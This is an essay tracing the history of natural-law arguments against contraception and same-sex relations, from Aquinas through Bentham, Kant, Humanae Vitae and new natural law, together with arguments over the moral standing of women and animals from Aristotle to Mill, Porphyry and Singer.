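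Aquinas adds that children need years of feeding and teaching from both parents, so he thinks sex also requires a lasting marriage. This addition deals with fornication, while the numbered argument deals with what he calls sins against nature. He lists four in *Whether the unnatural vice is a species of lust?*, an article of *Summa Theologiae*: masturbation, sex with animals, sex with someone of the same sex, and intercourse between a man and a woman in an unnatural manner. He does not name contraception in either place, but the argument easily extends to it, because a couple who withdraw or use a barrier deliberately make generation impossible.

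Aquinas uses "nature" to mean purpose, so showing that animals do such things or that many people enjoy them does not refute his argument. A critic has to deny either that semen has this one purpose or that we are obliged to follow the purposes of our organs. Few of his readers could deny the obligation, since they believed that God had assigned the purposes.

### Hands, barren wives and the order of sins

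Aquinas considers the objection that using a part of the body for something other than its natural purpose, such as walking on one's hands, is at most a slight sin. He replies that walking on one's hands does little harm to the human good, whereas misusing semen works against the survival of the species. He ranks this misuse second to murder, because murder destroys a human nature that already exists, while this sin prevents one from coming into existence.

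The reply reaches the same verdict by a different argument. If walking on one's hands is harmless, then diverting an organ from its purpose is not enough to make an act gravely wrong, so the gravity must come from the danger to the species. But no single act endangers the species, and a monk's vow of chastity prevents just as many births. Aquinas says elsewhere in *Summa Theologiae* that the duty to have children falls on humanity as a whole, so some people may leave it to others. By the same reasoning, a man who has fathered six children could argue that masturbating does not violate this duty.

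Sterile couples raise a different difficulty. Aquinas says that their intercourse is not against nature, because generation fails only "by accident", whereas in the sins against nature it is impossible in itself. He gives a similar answer about a rich woman who could bring up a child alone, saying that the rule follows what is common to the species and not individual variations. Many sensible rules ignore individual variations. A speed limit binds skilled drivers too, but that is because the police cannot easily tell who they are, whereas it is easy to tell that a woman of seventy will not conceive. Aquinas's answer also depends on how one describes the act. The infertile couple are an accidental exception if the act counts as intercourse between a man and a woman, but they are in the same position as two men if it counts as intercourse between people who cannot conceive together. Aquinas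 gives no reason for preferring the first description.

The third difficulty is how the argument ranks sins. In *Whether the unnatural vice is the greatest sin*, Aquinas raises the objection that adultery, seduction and rape injure a neighbour, while unnatural sins injure no other person. He replies that unnatural sins injure God, the author of nature. He therefore ranks them as the worst kind of lust, followed by incest, with rape below that. Masturbation is the least serious of the unnatural sins but, taken literally, the ranking still makes it worse than rape.

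Defenders point out that Aquinas ranks these acts only as sins of lust. Rape is also an injustice, and Crisis Magazine's *Human Nature and Aquinas’ Taxonomy of Sexual Sins* treats violence as a separate circumstance that makes any of the sins worse. On this reading, Aquinas need not have thought a masturbator worse overall than a rapist. That seems fair to him, but his ranking still makes rape a less serious sin of lust than consensual sex between two men.

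Aquinas was consistent in accepting this ranking, and people with strong independent grounds for a principle may reasonably accept an odd verdict. But his grounds here were a quotation from Augustine and a maxim that the worst corruption is that of first principles. The case probably troubled him less than modern readers because of an assumption about women that his opponents shared. He graded these sins partly by whose authority the woman was under, so he considered taking another man's wife a greater injustice than taking a woman who had only a guardian. He counted the woman's own suffering only as "the use of violence". The ranking should have been a warning, but Aquinas raised it as an objection to his own view and dismissed it.

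### What critics could print

Some of Aquinas's contemporaries may have pressed these objections in earnest. In 1277, three years after his death, the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, forbade anyone to teach 219 propositions, on pain of excommunication. One was that sex between unmarried people is not a sin. Another was that the sin against nature is contrary to the nature of the species but not to that of the individual. The second is a sharp objection because someone can grant that the species has a purpose and still question why that purpose should bind each member. Tempier named no authors, and no defence of this proposition survives.

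The first extended public defence of same-sex relations in English came almost five centuries later, in 1749. *Translation and the homosexual canon* recounts how Thomas Cannon published it in London as a pamphlet on pederasty and fled the country before his trial. A court sentenced his printer, John Purser, to a fine, prison and the pillory. No copy of the pamphlet is known, but the scholar Hal Gladfelder found long extracts in the indictment and published them in 2007. OutHistory's *Thomas Cannon* quotes his view that the text undermines any stable distinction between natural and unnatural desire. But the prosecutor chose the extracts, so Cannon's best arguments may be missing. Other fragments also come from the courts. In *Sodomy possessive individualism and godless nature*, Oosterhuis (2023) finds an early suggestion that such desires are innate in the case of a man named Taylor, who was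 hanged under George III.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote the fullest criticism of the argument in about 1785, but it first appeared in print only in 1978. In the essay, *Offences Against One's Self*, he looks for a reason to punish sex between men and says he has been "tormenting" himself "for years" to find one. He starts with harm. The partners are willing, he argues, so the act causes them pleasure and no pain, and it alarms nobody, because nobody has to take part. If either partner is unwilling, the act is a different offence, a kind of rape. Aquinas had treated the lack of a victim as an objection to answer, but Bentham thinks it nearly settles the matter.

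He then takes up the usual reasons for punishment. Montesquieu had claimed that the practice weakens men, and Bentham answers that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, whom everyone thought braver and stouter than modern Europeans. Voltaire had said that it would destroy mankind if it became general. Bentham replies that this would happen only if men gave up women altogether, and that a hundredth of men's sexual activity would be enough to maintain the population, which in any case depends on the food supply. Universal celibacy would end the human race, and he writes that if regard for population justified burning men who slept with men, monks "ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

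The joke about monks damages the argument from the survival of the species, which Aquinas used when he discussed walking on one's hands. It does less damage to the claim that misusing a faculty is wrong in itself, because a monk does not use the faculty at all. Bentham also attacks the word "unnatural". He says that if as many men freely chose men as chose women, there would be no reason to call only one taste natural. The taste for men would merely be unnecessary, like a taste for music. *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?* (Schofield, 2014) reports that in later manuscripts he argued that "unnatural" means only "not common". That is a good answer to people who use the word loosely, but it does not answer Aquinas, who meant that an act goes against the purpose of a faculty.

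Bentham shared some of his readers' disgust, and in 1785 he still wrote of "abominations" and "perverted taste". He also failed to distinguish sex between adults from sex between adults and minors, a distinction almost everyone now thinks essential. The Greek practice he defended was largely the love of boys, and *Jeremy Bentham on adult-child sex and infanticide* examines how far his principle would have left adults free to have sex with adolescents. Open discussion might have forced him to face that question.

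Bentham had good reason to avoid open discussion, since England was hanging about two men a year for sodomy in the early nineteenth century. The New Republic's *The Improlific Appetite*, a review of Louis Crompton's book on Byron, traces Bentham's writing on the subject from 50 pages of notes in 1774 to a last synopsis in 1824, and remarks that an open mind was then as dangerous as personal involvement. Schofield says that Bentham believed publication would ruin his reputation. Denis Diderot was similarly cautious in France. In *D'Alembert's Dream*, which he wrote in 1769, a doctor argues that nothing that exists can be against nature, but the work did not appear in print until 1830. Writers on contraception also took risks. Massachusetts jailed the physician Charles Knowlton in 1833 for a book of advice on it.

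Someone who read only published books would therefore find several centuries of near-agreement and might assume that it resulted from scrutiny. But dissent was dangerous, so the lack of published objections is weak evidence that people agreed. The critics may still have been wrong, and a competent Thomist could have pointed out gaps in Bentham's essay. But Thomists never had to answer his arguments in public, and he never received that criticism.

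### Kant's agreement

Immanuel Kant could publish on the subject in 1797 without such trouble because he agreed with the law. He also rejected much of the theory behind Aquinas's view, so his agreement with its conclusion looks like independent support. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that everyone sees at once that an unnatural use of one's sexual capacity violates a duty to oneself (Soble, 2003, *Kant and Sexual Perversion*). He then admits that it is "not easy to produce a rational proof" of this. He argues that a person who acts this way treats himself as a mere means to satisfy an animal impulse.

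Soble objects that this proof applies to any sex outside marriage, so it cannot show why Kant thinks the unnatural kinds are the worst. He concludes that Kant's appeals to nature express a feeling and do not support the argument. Kant also asked whether a man may sleep with his wife when she is pregnant or infertile, since this too ignores nature's purpose. He tentatively suggested that reason might permit it to prevent something worse.

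Kant was certain of the conclusion before he had a proof. When two philosophers grow up among people with the same revulsion and then look for reasons to justify it, their different arguments are not independent evidence for the conclusion. However, the conclusion is hard to separate from the rest of Kant's thought. *Animal Desire and Rational Nature* argues that philosophers who want a Kantian case for same-sex marriage will have to revise his theory of sexuality more radically than they have.

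### How the agreement broke up

In 1930 the Anglican Communion became the first large Christian body to allow contraception in some cases. Its assembly of bishops, the Lambeth Conference, had condemned contraception in 1908 and 1920, but now voted 193 to 67 to allow it where a couple felt a clear moral duty to limit their family and had a sound reason not to abstain from sex altogether. The bishops gave more weight to the situation of married people, without refuting the argument from purposes. They still condemned contraception used out of selfishness or for mere convenience.

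Pope Pius XI replied that December in *Casti Connubii* that no reason, however grave, can make something intrinsically against nature morally good. Physiologists had meanwhile worked out roughly when women are fertile, and in 1951 Pius XII allowed couples with serious reasons to confine intercourse to the infertile days. Augustine had attacked the Manichaeans, a rival religious movement, for recommending much the same thing. Critics began to ask why a couple may avoid conceiving by timing intercourse but not by using a barrier. Defenders answered that couples who abstain on fertile days are not misusing the sexual faculty when they have intercourse on other days. The distinction is real, but it is harder to explain what good it protects when couples using either method have the same aim and the same result.

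In Britain, the argument over sex between men focused on a separate question, whether the law should enforce morality. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be crimes, because there must be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". The committee did not say the acts were right. A committee of English Catholics, which held that they were sinful, had already given it similar advice.

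The judge Patrick Devlin objected in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may use the law to protect its morality much as it uses the law against treason. He identified that morality by what an ordinary reasonable person could not tolerate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied, most fully in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when their sexual morality changes. Hart also distinguished the morality a society happens to hold from the principles people can use to criticise it. Devlin's argument would protect a prevailing morality whether or not it was true, so it would not have supported Aquinas's argument even if it had succeeded. Parliament decriminalised the acts in England and Wales in 1967, after which people could question the principle with far less danger.

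The Catholic Church itself reopened the question of contraception in 1963, when John XXIII set up a commission to study it. Paul VI enlarged the commission to include married lay people, among them Patrick and Patricia Crowley, who collected testimony from Catholic couples. Many said that timing intercourse by the calendar had strained their marriages. In 1966 most of the commission's members favoured changing the teaching. The majority report accepted that sex has a procreative purpose, but argued that married life as a whole should be open to children and that each separate act need not be.

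A minority of the theologians disagreed. They conceded that reason alone might not settle the matter clearly. Their main argument was that if contraception were not intrinsically evil, the Church would have taught a grave error for centuries, and the Protestants would have been right in 1930. They held that God would not have allowed this, so the teaching must be true. The argument is sound in form for someone who believes that God protects the Church from such errors, but for anyone else it treats the principle's survival as evidence for it while discounting the objections it survived.

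In *Humanae Vitae*, issued in July 1968, Paul VI sided with the commission's minority. He held that God joined two meanings of the marriage act, the union of the spouses and the begetting of children, and that people may not separate them. He concluded that each act must remain open to life, and expressly rejected the argument that it was enough for married life as a whole to be open to it. He also said that the commission had not agreed and that some of its criteria departed from the Church's constant teaching.

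### The argument as philosophers now defend it

Germain Grisez, who had helped the commission's minority, later founded a school now known as new natural law. Its members reject Aquinas's inference from the purposes of organs, at least as the textbooks presented it. John Finnis of Oxford and Robert George of Princeton begin instead from basic goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, which anyone can see are worth having for their own sake. They count marriage among these goods, as a union of two people at every level of their being.

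The rest of their case depends on the claim that a human being is a living body, not a mind that owns one. Two people can therefore unite completely, they argue, only if their bodies unite, and touching is not enough. The parts of a body are united when they work together for a biological function of the whole, as the heart and lungs do. Each person has a complete set of organs for every such function except reproduction, for which a man and a woman each have half, so their bodies act as one in intercourse. On this view, other sexual acts may give pleasure and a feeling of closeness, but they use the body as a tool for producing an experience and so damage the unity of body and self.

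This is a serious theory because it explains why marriage involves sex when other deep friendships do not, and why adultery betrays a spouse in a way that confiding in somebody else usually doesn't. A critic who describes marriage as an especially close friendship should have another explanation for both. The theory also covers women, to whom an argument about semen barely applies.

Infertile couples are again the main difficulty. Finnis and George reply that conception happens, if at all, some time after intercourse and outside the spouses' control, so the spouses perform the same act whether or not a child follows, just as a baseball team is still playing baseball when it loses. Most acts of fertile couples do not produce a child either. The Church accepts a harsh consequence of this view. Canon law lets sterile people marry but not people who are permanently incapable of intercourse.

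Stephen Macedo answered in the 1990s that couples who know they are infertile have sex for pleasure and to express their love, as do committed gay couples. John Corvino makes the same comparison and adds that our organs have many uses. We use our mouths for eating, talking, licking stamps and kissing, and it seems arbitrary to call only one sort of kiss unnatural. Andrew Koppelman challenged the idea of a reproductive kind of act. He wrote that someone who points a gun and pulls the trigger behaves in a way suited to shooting, but that it matters a great deal whether the gun is loaded and whether the person knows it.

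Koppelman's objection seems the strongest of these. If a woman has no womb, it is hard to see what reproductive function her body and her husband's are carrying out together. Finnis and George can reply that the act still belongs to a kind defined by its function, as a blind eye is still an organ of sight. But a blind eye does not see, and the theory needs the couple actually to be united by what their bodies do. This is a different form of Aquinas's question about how to describe the act.

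Other defenders have returned to the older argument. Edward Feser, in *In Defense of the Perverted Faculty Argument* (2015), restores the Aristotelian theory behind it, in which what is good for a thing depends on its natural ends. He argues that if a faculty exists for some end, using it contrary to that end can't be good for us. He sees no harm in using it for something else or not using it at all. This answers the hand-walking objection better than Aquinas did, because it does not rely on danger to the species. A 2016 essay in *Public Discourse*, a conservative American journal, uses the same distinction against a critic who pointed out that we kick and pedal with our feet, though their purpose is walking. Infertile couples pass Feser's test, since they do nothing to frustrate the faculty they use. Feser has also tentatively suggested that perverting a faculty is self-defeating, like contradicting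 oneself.

The argument depends heavily on the distinction between using a faculty for something "other than" its purpose and using it in a way "contrary to" its purpose, but the distinction is not always easy to apply. Someone who chews sugarless gum stimulates digestion without eating anything, and few people think this is even slightly wrong. A defender might say that gum leaves the body ready for the next meal, but the same defense would cover condoms, since they leave a couple able to conceive later.

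Some of the sharpest criticism of Feser comes from people who share his conclusions. Another essay in Public Discourse (2019) argues that his approach must rely on unstated value judgments to decide which biological facts matter morally. Feser's *Foundations of sexual morality* (2017) criticises new natural law as a mistaken alternative. Irene Alexander has argued that the new school's rejection of the perverted-faculty argument conflicts with Church teaching, but Melissa Moschella denies that it does. As with slavery, the conclusion has stayed the same while the reasons changed. However, people can disagree about the reasons for a true conclusion, as mathematicians do about which proof of a theorem is best.

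Two recent critics think that something in the natural-law tradition is worth keeping. Fentiman (2025), a Reformed Protestant, is unusual in largely accepting Feser's theory of nature. In *Using Contraceptives may be in Accord with Natural Law & Scripture*, he argues that preventing conception on some occasions need not oppose the faculty's purpose in general, which is close to what the papal commission's majority said in 1966. Koppelman (2025) says that the conservative jurist Hadley Arkes makes natural law look less attractive than it is by tying it to inessential and disputed points.

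### Whether "rejected" is the right word

The Catholic Church has not rejected the principle. Its 1992 *Catechism* condemns contraception and masturbation, and says that homosexual acts close the sexual act to the gift of life. Leo XIV said in a 2025 interview that he thought a change of doctrine on sexuality highly unlikely, at least in the near future. In October 2026 he brought together 152 church leaders and theologians to assess how the Church had received *Amoris Laetitia*, Pope Francis's 2016 document on the family (McLellan, 2026, *Pope Leo urges frank reckoning with Catholic teaching on sex and marriage*). Leo asked the bishops to recognise grace even in situations of "apparent failure" (O’Connell, 2026, *‘We have much to learn from families’*). Two weeks later, he told a public audience that authentic love involves fidelity and a lifelong commitment (Peterson, *Protecting marriage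 more urgent than ever, pope says after surgery*). The Church has changed its emphasis in how it treats people while keeping the principle about acts.

Outside the Church, some parts of the principle have lost more support than others. Most Protestant churches now accept contraception, and large numbers of Catholics use it. Acceptance of same-sex relations has risen steeply in many Western countries, but dozens of countries still punish them. A minority of academic philosophers defend the principle, and their opponents think their arguments deserve a detailed reply, which nobody now thinks about Aristotle's theory of slavery.

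Many people, probably including most moral philosophers, no longer believe the principle, so it is fair to call it rejected. But calling the natural-law condemnation a long-lived moral error still requires an argument that it is false, whereas calling slavery one does not. That argument will probably have to address the case of the infertile couple.

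## Who was denied full moral standing

In *Politics*, Aristotle defended slavery as part of a larger argument that also held that men should rule women and human beings should rule animals. He excluded animals more completely than women. He thought a husband should rule his wife for her own good and as someone who was free, so her interests counted even though she did not have the final say about them. He wrote that animals exist for the sake of human beings, who may use them for food and clothing. Critics objected to both exclusions from antiquity onward, but mostly different critics objected to each, and those who defended women often used arguments that did not help animals or even counted against them.

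### Reason without authority

Aristotle held that a child's power to deliberate is immature and a woman's is "without authority". *The Constitution of the Soul* (Nielsen 2015) calls the claim about women puzzling and contentious. Scholars take it to mean either that a woman's reason fails to control her own desires or that her conclusions carry no weight with the men around her. Evidence could refute the first reading, though *Politics* offers none to support it. The second only describes Greek custom, so using it to justify that custom would be circular. Aristotle adds that the male is fitter to command except where a couple departs from nature, so he could treat any capable wife as an exception, much as he treated capable slaves. In his biology, he describes the female as a deformed male (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist History of Philosophy*).

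Christian writers held that women bore God's image but still concluded that they should be subject to men. Augustine taught that God made the rational souls of men and women equally in his image. Aquinas agreed that both sexes bear this image, but thought women would have been subject to men even without the Fall, because he believed reason was stronger in men. English law subordinated wives with little appeal to theory. William Blackstone explained in 1765 that marriage suspended a woman's legal existence and merged it with her husband's.

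### Objections before Mill

The best early objection, in Book V of Plato's *Republic*, is slightly older than Aristotle's claim. Socrates proposes that suitable women should guard and govern the ideal city alongside men. He then considers the counterargument that men and women should do different work because they differ in nature, and he and his friends have agreed that people should do the work that suits their natures. He answers that a difference counts only if it bears on the work. Bald men and long-haired men differ too, but if bald men make shoes, nobody would forbid long-haired men to make them. If the sexes differ only in that women bear children and men beget them, the difference has no bearing on government. Socrates also points out that people expect female watchdogs to hunt and guard with the males.

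Plato weakened the point himself by having Socrates add that men as a class surpass women at nearly everything, though many women surpass many men. Aristotle replied to the comparison with dogs but not to the one with cobblers. He said that animals have no households to manage. This assumes that managing the household falls to the wife, which was part of what Plato disputed.

Few women in the following centuries had the education to join the argument in writing. Christine de Pisan, a widow in Paris who supported her family by writing, was one who did. In *The Book of the City of Ladies* (1405), she describes picking up a satire on women and wondering why so many learned men say the same things against them. Their claims don't match her own character or what women of every rank have told her in confidence. Yet she decides that so many great scholars can't be wrong, and that her own ignorance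 must be hiding women's faults from her.

In the allegory that follows, Lady Reason corrects her. Reason explains that some men attack women out of jealousy and some out of regret for a wasted youth. Others repeat familiar authors to look well read. If Reason is right, the agreement of a hundred books may rest on the opinions of a few men. She also tells of Novella, the daughter of a law professor in Bologna. When he was busy, Novella gave his lectures from behind a curtain so that her beauty would not distract the students.

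Literariness' *Literary Criticism of Christine de Pisan* (2017) recounts a public quarrel over the *Roman de la Rose*, a popular love poem, in which de Pisan and the chancellor of the University of Paris opposed two royal secretaries, Jean de Montreuil and Pierre Col. Montreuil compared her to a Greek courtesan who had presumed to write against a philosopher. But de Pisan did not ask for equal power. The city in her book admits only virtuous women, and the book ends by advising wives to accept their husbands' authority.

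Over the next two centuries, most writers on her side argued that women were the better sex. They often borrowed the language and structure of the attacks they were answering, according to *The Superiority of Women in the Seventeenth Century* (Deslauriers 2021). Both sides assumed that one sex had to outrank the other. Marie de Gournay, who edited Montaigne's *Essays*, dropped this assumption in *Equality Between Men and Women* (1622). She argued that human beings are one kind with one rational soul, and that the sexes differ only for the sake of reproduction. She replied that if greater strength made men superior to women, it would also make beasts superior to men (cited on a University of Rochester course page). Parisian literary circles mocked her for trying to earn her living as a writer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marie Le Jars de Gournay*.

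François Poulain de la Barre, a follower of Descartes, developed a theoretical argument for the equality of the sexes in 1673. Aristotelians held that practical judgment works differently from theoretical knowledge, so they could accept that a woman might master geometry and still deny that she could govern. Poulain thought that all the sciences share one method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *François Poulain de la Barre*, he argued that anyone who can reason accurately about nature can learn to reason about law and politics. He also wrote that whatever men said about women was suspect, because men were "both judges and litigants". The encyclopedia links this remark to his view that self-interest shaped men's beliefs. Poulain expected someone to refute him, and when nobody did, he wrote out the case for men's superiority himself and answered it.

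Rousseau recognized that slavery makes people slavish, but he wrote in *Émile* (1762) that woman is made to please man and should be educated accordingly. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft applied his reasoning about slaves to women. She argued that women's love of dress and gallantry came from their training, and compared them to army officers, who were also sent into the world with manners in place of knowledge and had the same faults although they were men. Many critics attacked her life more readily than her argument, especially after her widower revealed in 1798 that she had borne a child outside marriage. The moralist Hannah More had already said she was determined not to read the book.

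### Mill on corrupted evidence

By then, good objections had made little difference for more than two thousand years. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill tries to explain why. He observes that an opinion rooted in feeling can grow stronger as the arguments go against it, because its holders conclude that their feeling must have a deeper basis. He accepts that custom counts against him and agrees to lose the case unless he can show that his "judge has been tampered with".

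Mill grants that a practice being universal may be good evidence in its favor if people tried several arrangements and kept the one that worked best. But he argues that nobody had compared the rule of men with equality or with the rule of women. In his account, men ruled at first because they were stronger, and the law then made their rule a right. It lasted because every man had a share in the power, because each woman lived under the eye of the man she would have had to resist, and because women were raised to believe that they were submissive by nature. If he is right, we should expect the arrangement to last whether or not it was just.

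The argument about women's nature goes further:

1. A difference between the sexes is natural only if education and circumstances can't explain it.
2. To find out what they can't explain, one has to know how they form character, and nobody knows this well enough.
3. People have observed women only in a state of subjection to men.
4. So nobody knows the nature of women.

Mill compares men to someone who keeps half a tree in a vapour bath and the other half in snow, and believes that it grew that way by itself. He thinks asking women would not yet settle what they are like by nature. Women had given little testimony, he writes, and that little was "mostly suborned". A wife has reason to show her husband only what pleases him, and women who publish depend on men for their success.

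Earlier critics had attacked the principle by pointing to capable women or by denying that sex was relevant. Mill also attacked the test people used to check it. Suppose a jurist in 1800 notices that England has never had a great woman judge, and takes this as support for the view that women cannot judge. He would see no women judges whether or not women had the ability, because they could not be appointed. The observation is equally expected on either view, so even centuries of it cannot support one over the other.

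By the same reasoning, no one can be confident that the sexes are equal by nature. Mill accepts this, but his proposal doesn't require such confidence. A law barring women from a job is unnecessary if no woman can do it, and wastes ability if some can. He also sees that women's successes under subjection reveal more about their abilities than their failures do. It proved very little that no woman had written an *Iliad*, but Elizabeth I's reign showed that a woman could govern a country.

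James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and critic of Mill, replied in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) that men are stronger than women in body, mind and character, which he thought too plain to need proof. Mill had just rejected this kind of observation as evidence. Stephen's argument about marriage was better. He feared that if either spouse could leave at will, the wife would suffer more, so legal equality would deprive her of the protection she had. That fear was reasonable in 1873, though wives were so dependent partly because of the laws he was defending.

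Women who opposed reform are a greater difficulty for Mill's argument. In 1889 more than a hundred prominent women signed an appeal against giving women the vote. If Mill treats women's consent as improperly obtained and their protests as sincere, it is hard to see what any woman could say that would count against him. Part of the answer is that courts also give more weight to a witness who suffers for her testimony than to one who gains by it. The rest is that Mill wanted to open the occupations to women and see what they did, which does not depend on how many women spoke for or against reform.

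### The case against animals

Within months of Wollstonecraft's book, Thomas Taylor, a translator of Greek philosophy, published an anonymous parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that if women had rights, then so did animals. The joke depended on readers finding the second claim absurd. Gournay's remark about beasts also took their inferiority for granted, and Descartes, whose method had helped Poulain, compared animals to machines. Many of the best arguments for women appealed to the reason they shared with men, so they left unchallenged the principle that moral standing depends on reason. Taylor later translated Porphyry, a third-century Platonist who had argued seriously on behalf of animals.

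Porphyry's main opponents were the Stoics. According to *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals* (Sirkel 2021), they argued that justice grows from an attachment that begins with one's family and extends to every being that shares in reason. They concluded that, since animals have no reason, nothing we do to them is just or unjust. They added that if justice did cover animals, we would have to either wrong them constantly or stop using them and give up civilised life. This second argument concerns only what people would lose by treating animals justly. The Council of the Indies made much the same argument about slaves in 1685.

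The Stoic Chrysippus said that a pig's soul serves as salt to keep its meat fresh. Carneades, a sceptic, replied that a thing benefits when it fulfils the purpose it was made for, so on this theory the pig must benefit from being eaten. In *De esu carnium I*, Plutarch tried to shift the burden of proof to meat-eaters. He wondered about the state of mind of the first man who put a dead animal to his lips, rather than explaining why Pythagoras gave up meat.

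Porphyry wrote the fullest ancient defence of animals, *On Abstinence from Killing Animals*. He argues that animals perceive, remember, learn and avoid traps, and that this takes some degree of reason. The Stoics had said that a lion is only "as it were" angry and a stag "as it were" afraid. Porphyry answers that one might as well say that animals "as it were" live. The Stoics could use the phrase to dismiss any evidence, as Hume could with his parrot comparison. To the objection that animals cannot speak, Porphyry replies that Greeks do not understand Scythians either, and that ravens could say the same of us. He blames the denial of animal reason on self-love, and says that people's greed for meat makes animals seem irrational to them, a suggestion that psychologists have since tested.

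Scholars disagree about what Porphyry himself believed. G. Fay Edwards reads him as arguing only that the Stoics, given their own theories, ought to call animals rational. Sirkel thinks Porphyry credits animals with some reason but does not make justice depend on it, since he describes justice as not harming whatever does no harm. On either reading, he no longer shared the assumption that only rational beings can suffer injustice. But he addressed his advice about diet to philosophers and did not expect soldiers or athletes to follow it.

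Augustine, who knew other works by Porphyry, wrote that the commandment against killing does not protect animals because they do not share our reason. Arguing against the Manichaeans, who thought it wrong to kill animals, he acknowledged that we can tell from their cries that they die in pain. He held that this need not concern us because we have no community of law with them. Later critics based their case on the pain he had acknowledged.

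Aquinas taught that less perfect things exist for the sake of more perfect ones, as plants do for animals and animals for us. He said that if Scripture seems to forbid cruelty to animals, it is because cruel habits may spread to our treatment of people, or because the animal belongs to somebody. Kant turned the first reason into a theory of indirect duties, which concern animals but which we owe to human beings. In his lectures he imagines a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work. Kant says the man does not wrong the dog, but damages his own kindness, which he owes to other people. On the same grounds, Kant condemned overworking animals and painful experiments done out of mere curiosity.

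It is hard to explain why cruelty to animals should corrupt anyone. Beating a dog might make people violent to their neighbours in a way that breaking chairs does not, because a dog suffers much as a person does, but then the suffering already looks like a reason not to beat the dog. Robert Nozick added that if animals do not matter, someone who keeps this firmly in mind should not be corrupted by hurting them. A Kantian can say that indifference to pain is a vice whatever its effects. That seems right, but it is hard to say why it is a vice if the pain itself does not matter. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, has given up the indirect view and argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that Kant's own principles support duties to animals themselves.

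Humphry Primatt, an Anglican clergyman, had attacked the older form of the argument in 1776. He wrote that pain is pain, whether a man or a beast suffers it. He reasoned that since a white man's colour gives him no right to tyrannise over a black man, a human being's greater intelligence gives him no right to torment an animal. He also used the doctrine that animals have no life after death, which had usually counted against them, to argue that nothing can ever make up for their misery in this one. Bentham made the point about pain famous in a footnote published in 1789, where he argued that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Both men still thought it permissible to kill animals for food, Bentham because animals do not dread the future and a butcher usually gives them a quicker death than nature would.

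### The argument from marginal cases

Bentham's footnote also says that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Porphyry had compared animals with human beings in a similar way. Many people live by their senses alone, he wrote, and some are more savage than any beast. If we owe justice to them, he asked, how can we owe none to the ox that ploughs for us? Sirkel counts this as a version of what philosophers now call the argument from marginal cases:

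1. Whatever mental capacity all human beings have, such as the capacity to feel pain, some animals have too.
2. Whatever mental capacity no animal has, such as advanced reasoning, some human beings lack. Newborns lack it, and so do people with very severe cognitive disabilities.
3. Species alone makes no moral difference.
4. So no difference in mental capacity, and no difference in species, justifies giving full standing to every human being and to no animal.

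Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* objects to the argument's usual name because it suggests that some human beings are marginal, and extends the argument to relationships as well as capacities. The argument shows that three common beliefs conflict: that all human beings have full moral standing, that no animals do, and that capacities explain the difference. It does not settle which belief to give up. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *marginal cases on trial*, answers the worry that people might use the argument to take rights away from human beings.

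Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. He argues that an experimenter who would use an animal, but not an orphaned human infant with no greater capacities, is favouring his own species as a racist favours his own race. But Singer judges acts by their consequences, so he cannot rule out every experiment on such infants or animals. Tom Regan argues that infants and people with severe disabilities have a claim on us because they have desires and feelings and a life that goes well or badly for them. Many animals are also "subjects-of-a-life" in this sense, so Regan gives them rights that no benefit to others can override, which lets him rule out all such experiments. *Introduction to Part One* describes his view as an expansion of Kant's focus on rational beings.

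Some defenders of human priority reply that a being's standing depends on its kind. A human being who cannot reason still belongs to a species whose members normally can. Altmann calls this the argument from species normality in *Marginal Cases Versus Species Normality*. Aquinas reasoned similarly when he judged the intercourse of infertile couples by what is common to the species. The reply fits the ordinary view that being unable to speak is a misfortune for a child but not for a dog. But it makes one individual's treatment depend on what others can do. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who learned to read and wanted to attend university, and thought it would be absurd to refuse him because other chimpanzees cannot read. Similar reasoning about kinds kept able women out of the professions. A defender can reply that membership in a kind may give individuals protection but never take opportunities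 away. That rule is attractive, but it needs a justification that does not already assume human beings come first.

Others appeal to relationships. Perhaps we owe more to fellow human beings than to animals, just as we may owe more to our own children than to strangers. Cora Diamond argued in 1978 that we refuse to eat our dead because people are not something to eat, not because we have examined their capacities, and she thinks Singer's approach misses this. Her description of how we live seems accurate, but people have felt the same closeness to their own nation or race, so the feeling needs further support. If the relationship must be personal, the argument also fails to protect an orphan whom nobody loves.

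Contractualists hold that morality consists of the rules that rational agents would agree to live by. Peter Carruthers argues that such agents would protect all human beings, partly because any line drawn among them would invite abuse and partly because people care deeply about their relatives. These agents would not give animals the same rights, because animals cannot take part in the agreement. Norcross replies that contract theories fail to justify the difference and that the best-known versions beg the question against animals. Regan made a similar complaint about Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents or place in society. Regan asked why they should know their species. Carruthers can answer that a contract has to be between agents who can keep it. But then infants are protected only because of how their protection affects the agents,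 so the duty to protect them is indirect, as Kant thought our duties regarding animals were.

The appeal to kinds seems the best of these replies because it at least protects the child for the child's own sake. But none of them justifies treating an animal's pain as if it did not matter.

### Witnesses

Plato, Poulain and Mill show that men could find strong objections to the subordination of women. Women could add information, such as what women of every rank had confided to de Pisan. But readers who accepted Aristotle's view that a woman's judgment lacks authority had reason to discount what women said, including their objections to that view.

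Animals can't tell us whether the Stoics were wrong about them, so people have to judge from their behaviour, and Mill's worry applies there too. A hen in a bare cage does very little that suggests a mind, because the cage prevents most of what hens do. Mill's remedy, to remove the barrier and watch, also works in part. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues let farmed mink push open weighted doors to reach additions to their cages. The mink worked hardest for a pool of water, and when the researchers shut them out of it, their stress hormones rose about as much as when they went without food. An experiment like this can show what an animal wants and how badly, but not whether a painless death wrongs the animal, which is where Bentham and Regan disagree.

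Many of the human beings in the argument from marginal cases cannot testify either. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, has objected that philosophers who compare people with such disabilities to animals usually know very little about those people. Her objection does not refute the argument, which requires only that some human beings have no greater capacities than some animals. But parents can correct an outsider's description of their child, and nobody who lives with an animal can describe it in nearly as much detail.

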